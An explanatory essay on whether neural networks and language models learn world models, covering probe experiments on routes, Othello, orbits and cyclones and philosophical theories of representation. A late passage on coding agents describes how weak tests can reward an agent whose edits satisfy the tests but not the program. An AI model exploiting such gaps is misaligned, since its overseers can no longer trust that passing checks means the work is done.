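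Different training can also make the routes more coherent. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes instead of one. With ordinary training, compression was 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes were valid when random detours replaced three-quarters of the turns. Also training a model to predict its own next activation raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 per cent. Training it to predict several turns ahead instead gave the same 95 per cent of valid routes, but compression was only 0.64, so handling detours well doesn't require treating equivalent histories alike.

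Training a model to predict further ahead can teach it false links. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contains, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such false links by training the model's predictions to match its later activations, which also improved how it handled detours on the taxi data.

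### Which structure does a model fall back on?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test based on how a model learns a new task. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on a few examples of a task whose answers depend only on the state of the world. Many rules fit those examples, so the model's answers to new inputs indicate which inputs it treats as alike.

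In a test on Othello, researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to two histories that lead to the same board, but should not consistently do so for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The second score fell to 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. This suggests that the network relies partly on the set of legal moves, which is what its original training rewarded.

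These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a transformer that had never trained on Othello did at least as well, with 0.71 and 0.84. But the trained network must have learned something useful about the board, because it was much better at learning the board's real properties. For example, it reached 96 per cent accuracy on which colour had more discs, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. The test also used only reorderings of one set of ten opening moves, a narrow sample of the game.

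### Planets without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these paths by a force between two bodies,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether it would make the same step. Its predictions of new orbits were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

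The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Predictions from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples. The differing formulas show that the network's predictions didn't follow one law. They may not describe anything the network computes, though, because a formula search returns a result even when the predictions are poor.

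The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the simple method received the planet's mass, m₂, directly. The network had to infer it from the planet's positions, which barely depend on it when the planet is much lighter than its sun. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. In a further experiment, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements depend on both masses, but the network still didn't recover Newton's law.

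They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, and the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces.

A model can predict a circular orbit perfectly without any information about the force at other distances. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare Newton's law with one in which the pull grows in proportion to distance. If both pulls have strength 1 at distance 1, an object circling at that distance follows the same path under either law. No recording of the circle can show which law is true, however long or precise it is. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 can show this, because the pull there is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the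 other.

The transformer's training data resolved this ambiguity because it included orbits of many sizes and shapes. Under Newton's law, the sun lies at one focus of each ellipse and larger orbits take longer, whereas under the other law, the sun would lie at the centre and every orbit would take the same time. But the network could still continue each ellipse without computing a force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study recorded positions. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which ones were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. The force depends on distance, so a network that represents distances badly can hardly compute it.

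Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a planet's coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to make the models less sensitive to their own errors. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force on it less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location, speed and direction.

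The networks with longer histories made better predictions. Their structure wasn't wrong, since the planets did move in ellipses, but it would be much less useful for a problem that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. These results also don't show that the two-position networks discovered gravity in general. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether the networks used this force to make their predictions.

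Scientists can check these networks because they already know the law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* notes that people also use predictive models to study chemical compounds that nobody has made yet. For those compounds, good predictions in familiar cases may be the only evidence available.

### Storms that look alike

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, treat a structural match as a requirement for using a model in science. Let y be the physical state of a system and z the network's activation. They call the activation structurally isomorphic to the system if

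z = Ay + ε,

where A is a fixed linear map that never sends two different states to the same activation, and the error ε stays small under all conditions. This is looser than Newman's definition because it allows errors, but it also requires the map to be linear and to work everywhere. They consider such a match necessary for scientific understanding but not sufficient. For example, a network might represent a storm's pressure and wind correctly but lack other facts needed to explain how it develops.

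Their benchmark, TC-Bench, contains infrared satellite images of 3,928 tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024. They tested three consequences of a structural match in vision networks such as DINOv2 and DINOv3:

- a linear probe should recover the pressure at the storm's centre;
- changes in the probe's output over three hours should match the changes in pressure;
- the recovered pressures and winds should fit together, with stronger winds near the equator for the same central pressure.

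All three became less accurate for intense storms (central pressure below 980 hectopascals). On the third test, the typical error rose from about 20 to 55 per cent. In DINOv3, the activations for these storms also bunched together and varied in far fewer directions. Storms with pressures of 905 and 915 hectopascals can look almost identical, and the networks gave them similar activations.

Intense storms are harder to judge from images, but this doesn't fully explain the failure. Networks trained from scratch to predict pressure from the same images made smaller errors, so the images contained information that the probes couldn't recover from the general-purpose networks. Probes with hidden layers were also less accurate for intense storms.

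A more familiar test on new data had not revealed this. Yao and colleagues trained probes on storms from all but one meteorological agency, and the probes did well on storms from the remaining agency. Most storms are moderate, so changing the agency mainly tests whether a probe works in another region or with other recording methods. Testing whether the network represents pressure requires varying the pressure itself, including across values where the storms' appearance hardly changes.

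## When does a matching structure represent the world?

If a network did track the central pressure of every storm, however intense, its activations would share a structure with the storms. A fence's shadow also shares a structure with the fence, but we don't call the shadow right or wrong about it. Philosophers of mind also ask when a matching structure in the brain represents the world, and many of them think that structural correspondence is part of what makes a state a representation.

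### Why a match is not enough

In an example Robert Cummins gave in 1996, a toy car with no sensors has to get through a maze. As it moves, its rear wheels pull a card through the car, and a pin running along a winding slit in the card steers the front wheels. If the slit bends where the maze does, the car reaches the exit. The shape of the slit explains the car's success, much as a map's accuracy explains why a traveller arrives.

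But correspondence alone can't make the slit represent the maze. Under a suitable mapping, the same slit matches countless other things, such as last year's share prices. Correspondence also runs both ways, yet the maze does not represent the slit. And if a slit represented whatever it matched, one with a misplaced bend would perfectly represent some other maze instead of misrepresenting this one.

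In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defended a structural theory in which physical relations inside a system preserve relations among things outside it. This excludes relations that exist only as lists of pairs, but any brain or computer has a great many physical relations, and each matches many things in the world. Defenders of structural theories therefore usually add a condition. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams writes that they broadly agree that a correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

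### Place cells in the rat

The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one particular place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so activity in one tends to set off the other, though the cells are not laid out like the places. When the rat is resting or about to move, place cells also fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes to places where it has found food. In several models of route planning, the rat uses this activity to find the shortest route.

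Suppose a rat at A can reach food at D either through B, or through C and then E. Cells a, b, c, d and e match these places. Activity can spread from a to b to d in two steps, or from a to c to e to d in three. If the rat follows the shorter sequence, it takes the shorter route. This works because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are next to each other.

Newman's method can still produce a rival interpretation. We can pair cell b with place E and cell e with place B, leave the other pairs alone, and call two places "near*" whenever the cells now paired with them activate each other. The connections between the cells match near* exactly as well as they match real nearness. But A is near* E although no path joins them directly, so near* can't explain how the rat gets to the food in two steps.

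One can also invent relations among the cells. In an example Williams borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to preserve some relation among things in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to these shades, so they don't represent that relation.

On Shea's account, the relation inside the system must be one that its processing responds to, and the relation in the world must matter to what the system has to do. The rat's biology and its need for food determine both relations before anyone looks for a match. This blocks Newman's construction, but only by bringing in causes and success, which are not purely structural. Carnap's founded relations served the same purpose in his system.

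The rat's map also depends on more than the connections between its cells. In a square box with bare walls, the pattern of neighbouring places has the same symmetries as an Othello board, so the connections alone wouldn't determine which cells stand for which corner. A cell stands for one corner rather than another because it fires when the rat is there. Once most cells have a place, a new cell that didn't respond to any place could still get one from its connections, just as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a town because of where it lies among the labelled ones.

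### What counts as using a relation?

Some critics think exploitation is too easy to achieve. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, discusses a cricket with a hearing cell that switches on when it detects a bat's ultrasound. The cell might fire 50 times faster when on than when off, and the ultrasound might have a frequency 20,000 times that of ordinary background noise. The relation between the cell's two states then matches the relation between the two sounds, and the match helps the cricket escape. If such a match is enough for structural representation, even a thermostat has structural representations, and the theory no longer separates maps from simple detectors.

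Artiga replies that these critics rely on a loose definition, which requires only that the system use each state. A stricter definition also requires the system to use the relation between states, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map to judge the distance between two cities. The cricket doesn't compare "on" with "off", so it fails the stricter test, while a rat that compares sequences of place cells passes. But Artiga doubts that stricter definitions rescue the theory. The added requirements, rather than the matching structure, may explain representation, and the systems that meet them may have little else in common.

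Shea makes a related distinction between structural representations and signals that are merely organised. In an organised set, stronger activity might stand for a larger quantity. One rule then determines what every signal stands for, but the relation between two signals doesn't itself represent anything.

If a language model's activations for northern cities lie further along some direction than those for southern cities, they are organised in Shea's sense. A model that predicts the word "Europe" from one city's position along that direction uses a single signal. To exploit the map, it would have to use the relation between two cities' activations, for example to work out which city is farther north. The experiments on which of two people was born first come closer to testing this than those on which country a city is in.

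The opposite objection is that requiring exploitation is too demanding. *Representation and unexploited content* argues that a representation can have content that its owner can't yet exploit, and that theories tying content to function wrongly exclude this. The network trained on Manhattan taxi routes is a possible example, since its activations contain accurate coordinates that it may never use. If further training taught it to use them, we might say that it had represented them all along. A defender of the requirement could agree about everything the network does now, but would say that before that training the coordinates were available and did not yet represent anything.

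### The octopus under the sea

A language model's success doesn't seem to depend on anything outside text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the language means.

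A structural theorist might answer that something inside the octopus could match the islands. Williams thinks this answer is too quick, because the match could be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else. For example, a model's activations for colour words might match the colours only because they match how people use the words, which reflects how the colours are related. The model would then be exploiting a correspondence with text.

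Williams therefore asks whether the model's processing is sensitive to relations between its activations. The best evidence he finds is a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. At certain layers, models added a vector to the activation that changed their provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector while a model processed other questions, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

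Williams speculates that models compute the offset between one country and its capital and apply it to another country. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because a model can add a fixed vector that means roughly "give the capital" without comparing any country's activation with its capital's.

For an internal structure to represent a matching structure in the world, the system must do more than respond to the internal relations. The outside structure must also help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, they would not represent the asteroids, because the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches its food. To apply this requirement to a language model, we need to know what counts as success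 for the model.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. Nearly everyone still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and a language model that nobody has retrained does the same. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on what it is supposed to do.

| Situation | Model's answer | As a statement about Poland | As a prediction of what people write |
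|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Warsaw | Right | Right |
| After the move, before the news spreads | Warsaw | Wrong | Right |
| After the move, before the news spreads | Kraków | Right | Wrong |
| After the news has spread | Warsaw | Wrong | Wrong |

The model's answer can be judged by whether it is true of the world or by whether it correctly predicts text. These standards usually give the same result, so the model's usual answers can't show which one applies. They differ only when the facts have changed and the text has not. If Poland moved its capital, people who still wrote "Warsaw" would be wrong, and they could be wrong because their words are about Poland. But if the model's task is only to predict text, its answer of "Warsaw" would not be a mistake.

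To decide between the standards, Williams follows Shea in looking at how a system came to behave as it does. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying things because such things have usually been flies, and flies have fed frogs. Catching food is therefore the frog's task, and the frog fails when it swallows something small and dark that isn't food. Natural selection shaped this habit, but learning from feedback can also give a system a task.

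Training a language model to predict the next token favors whatever continuation the text contains, whether true or false. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Raters may prefer honest and helpful answers, so the meaning and truth of an answer can affect which behaviors training reinforces. Williams concludes that a model trained only on next-token prediction has the task of producing probable text, whereas one also trained on feedback can have the task of giving answers that fit the facts.

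This assumes the raters are well informed. In the weeks after Poland's move, a rater who hadn't heard about it would prefer "Warsaw", and the second network would learn to prefer it too. Such training directly rewards approval. Truth affects the reward only as far as raters know the answer or check it, which is more likely for capital cities than for hard questions in medicine or law.

### When text and world share a structure

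If we replace a fly with a dark pellet that looks the same, the frog gets no food. But if we changed Poland's capital and left the training text as it is, prediction training would adjust the model's weights in exactly the same way. The world helps explain why people write "Warsaw", but it affects this training only through what they write. Under Shea's account, a correspondence in such a case doesn't count if it explains success only because of a further correspondence that explains it more directly.

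A model that only predicts text might represent the world as a step towards its predictions. For example, to continue a passage in which someone bad at geography names a country's capital, it might start with the true capital and then work out what mistake the writer would make. A match between the model's internal structure and the real world would then help explain how well it predicts the text. But the model might instead rely directly on which names occur together.

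Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. In some texts, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of names, and see which change helps the model more. The measure of help would be more accurate text predictions for a model trained only on prediction, and more truthful answers for one trained on feedback.

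Chen and colleagues' experiment, which shifted the apparent locations of cities, doesn't meet this standard. Williams notes that they judged their models by whether the answers were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. They also changed only the match with real geography and did not compare it with a match to word statistics.

Even the proposed experiment needs cases in which the text and the world differ. If every country's capital were also the city most often mentioned with it, any edit that improved the model's match to the world would also improve its match to the text, and vice versa. The experiment could then show that the model uses the shared structure, but not whether it represents countries or words.

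The half-turn of the Othello board sets a similar limit, because the network's success depends as much on the rotated board as on the original. Requiring exploitation rules out the vast majority of Newman's invented relations, because they make no difference to success, but it does not distinguish between two structures that would make exactly the same difference.

### Meaning without reference

Some researchers think the octopus story starts from the wrong idea of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that we understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine is possible. Knowing what stamps look like also doesn't give us the meaning of "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of glass, or sell stamps that exist only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people buy them to have letters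 delivered.

On this view, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but it may have much of the rest. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains evidence of these roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as the Moon's path contains evidence of the gravity that produced it. They also argue that to find out what meanings a model has, we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because we can't tell from its training.

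This is a good reason not to treat meaning as all or nothing, but it doesn't explain how a role connects a word to the world. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relationships let one work out what a word refers to, which is true of "postage stamp" if "letter" and "payment" already refer to something. But if every word had only a role, Newman's argument would apply to the whole vocabulary, and any large enough collection of things could fill the roles. Structure therefore isn't enough without another kind of connection to the world. Piantadosi and Hill's view allows for one, since they treat reference as one part of the role that some concepts have.

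### Causes and information

A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it represents only the twin who stood in front of the camera. Causal theories of representation build on cases like this. On these theories, the seeds laid out by the crow in Kenneth Li's story represent the friends' game, rather than another game with the same moves, because the crow heard the friends call out their moves.

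In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this approach to language models. They start with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, when each definition leads only to more symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but their vectors seem to need a connection to the world just as much.

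Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that the puzzle concerns referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it is about. Like Williams, they think human feedback can supply this connection through a model's history. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they also accept that some models achieve it in limited domains without such feedback, and asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models can have grounding, not that they understand, but this still matters because a state has to be about something before it can be wrong. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) focuses mostly on how referential grounding relates to relational grounding, which is close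 to the question of how causes and structure fit together.

A simpler causal reply to Bender and Koller is that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes a model's activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein see no obvious reason why the length of this causal chain should rule out reference. But the link between a word and its object is often weak. Williams notes that people write about absent, future, imaginary and false things all the time, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

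The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned an informational theory into tests for language models. The tests combine probes with interventions that check whether performance gets worse. Harding lets the researcher choose the task, whereas Williams wants to derive it from the model's training. Choosing the task makes the tests easier to run, but in the Warsaw case the result then depends on that choice.

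Interpretability researchers often assume without comment that activity matching the input data also matches the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a representation as activity that corresponds appropriately to features of the input data "and hence the external world". This inference is fairly safe for camera images, but whether it holds for text is the point in dispute.

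### Do language models meet every theory at once?

Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose among the theories. They take five conditions from the literature and argue that language models meet each of them:

- their internal states carry information about the world;
- those states affect what the models do;
- the models reason with them in familiar ways;
- the states share a structure with what they represent;
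- a process of selection produced them.

They reply to Bender and Koller that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite experiments in which transformers trained on the outputs of a hidden process learned to track the probabilities of its hidden states. They also accept that structure alone does not determine what a state refers to.

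Their argument makes it hard to dismiss language models on general grounds, but it does not establish what any particular activation represents. The evidence for the five conditions comes from different systems. Much of the evidence for information and causal influence comes from Othello-GPT, while the evidence for structure comes from how GPT-3 and some older language models handle colours and directions. A convincing case would show one state in one model meeting all five conditions with respect to the same thing. The selection condition also raises the Warsaw problem again. Training selects some weights over others, but we still have to ask whether it selects them for matching the world or for matching text.

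Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of suitable texts, rather than the world or language in general. Ruyant treats a language model as a tool, like a map or a scientific model, and holds that norms for its proper use determine what it represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon if somebody tries to use it in Brussels. The makers of a language model decide which texts to train it on and which answers to reward, so its outputs are examples of what they consider appropriate. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, and people who treat its answers as direct reports about the world are misusing it.

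Some of Ruyant's arguments are weak. One is that tokens can be meaningless pieces of words. For example, some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". But letters don't stand for parts of the world either, and written words still refer to things. Another is that the models learn from text and not directly from the world, but most people learn about ancient Rome that way too.

More importantly, Ruyant asks a different question. Norms of use can determine what a map represents for its readers, but not what a rat's place cells represent. A language model, considered as a tool, could represent suitable texts and still contain activations that represent cities. Ruyant's account explains why a fluent answer is not evidence of truth, but whether the model contains such activations depends on its internal workings.

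### Models that see, act and learn from results

Williams's argument is about text-only models, and Ruyant sets images aside. Many current models accept images, use tools and learn from the results of their actions, so the Warsaw case no longer fully describes them.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that images weaken the octopus objection, because a model can place a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same space of vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The way some of these models learn supports the claim that images are not sufficient. In one common method, the model has to tell whether a picture and a caption belong together. Suppose somebody paints stripes on a mule, photographs it and captions the photo "zebra". The training rewards the model for matching the two, exactly as it would if the animal were a real zebra.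 Cameras shorten the causal path from an animal to an activation and can determine which animal a picture shows, but the training still rewards agreement with what people wrote.

Tools change the Warsaw case more directly. A model that can search the web might find the Polish government's announcement and answer "Kraków", even though it was trained before the move. This makes the answer sensitive to the facts, but it doesn't show that the model exploits an internal map of countries and capitals, because the model can look up the answer without one.

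Rewarding a model for results, unlike training it to predict text, can make its success depend on the thing itself rather than on what people say about it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, models that plan a change to a program, edit several files, run tests and try again when the tests fail. Developers can also train models on tasks like this and reward them when the program works. Suppose an agent has to rename a function that five files use. If its record of the program leaves out one of those files, its edits break the program. If a sixth file also used the function, the same five edits would fail, even if everyone's opinions about the program stayed the same. The reward depends on the program itself, as in the example of the frog and the pellet.

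A program is also text, but the model has to match what this particular program does, not what programmers usually write. For robots, the relevant structure is physical. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E, a Google system that combines a language model with a robotic arm. It can fetch a bag of crisps from a counter, and whether it succeeds depends on where the bag is.

Rewards for results have their own version of the Warsaw problem. If the tests never run the fifth file, an agent that forgets it gets the same reward as one that remembers it. Training then favours a record that matches the tests, and that record may not match the program. Similarly, a robot trained in a simulator might learn the simulator's errors about friction. The more independently a reward checks what we care about, the more reason we have to think that training has given the model the task of getting it right.

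Even then, we would need to find the structure and show that the model uses it. A coding agent could succeed by searching all the files for the function's name each time, without keeping any record of how the files are connected. To test for a record, researchers could take away the search tool after the agent has read the files. They could then edit the activations that seem to link one file to the function and see whether the agent skips that file. They could also edit several links at once and check whether the agent succeeds less often as its record becomes less accurate.
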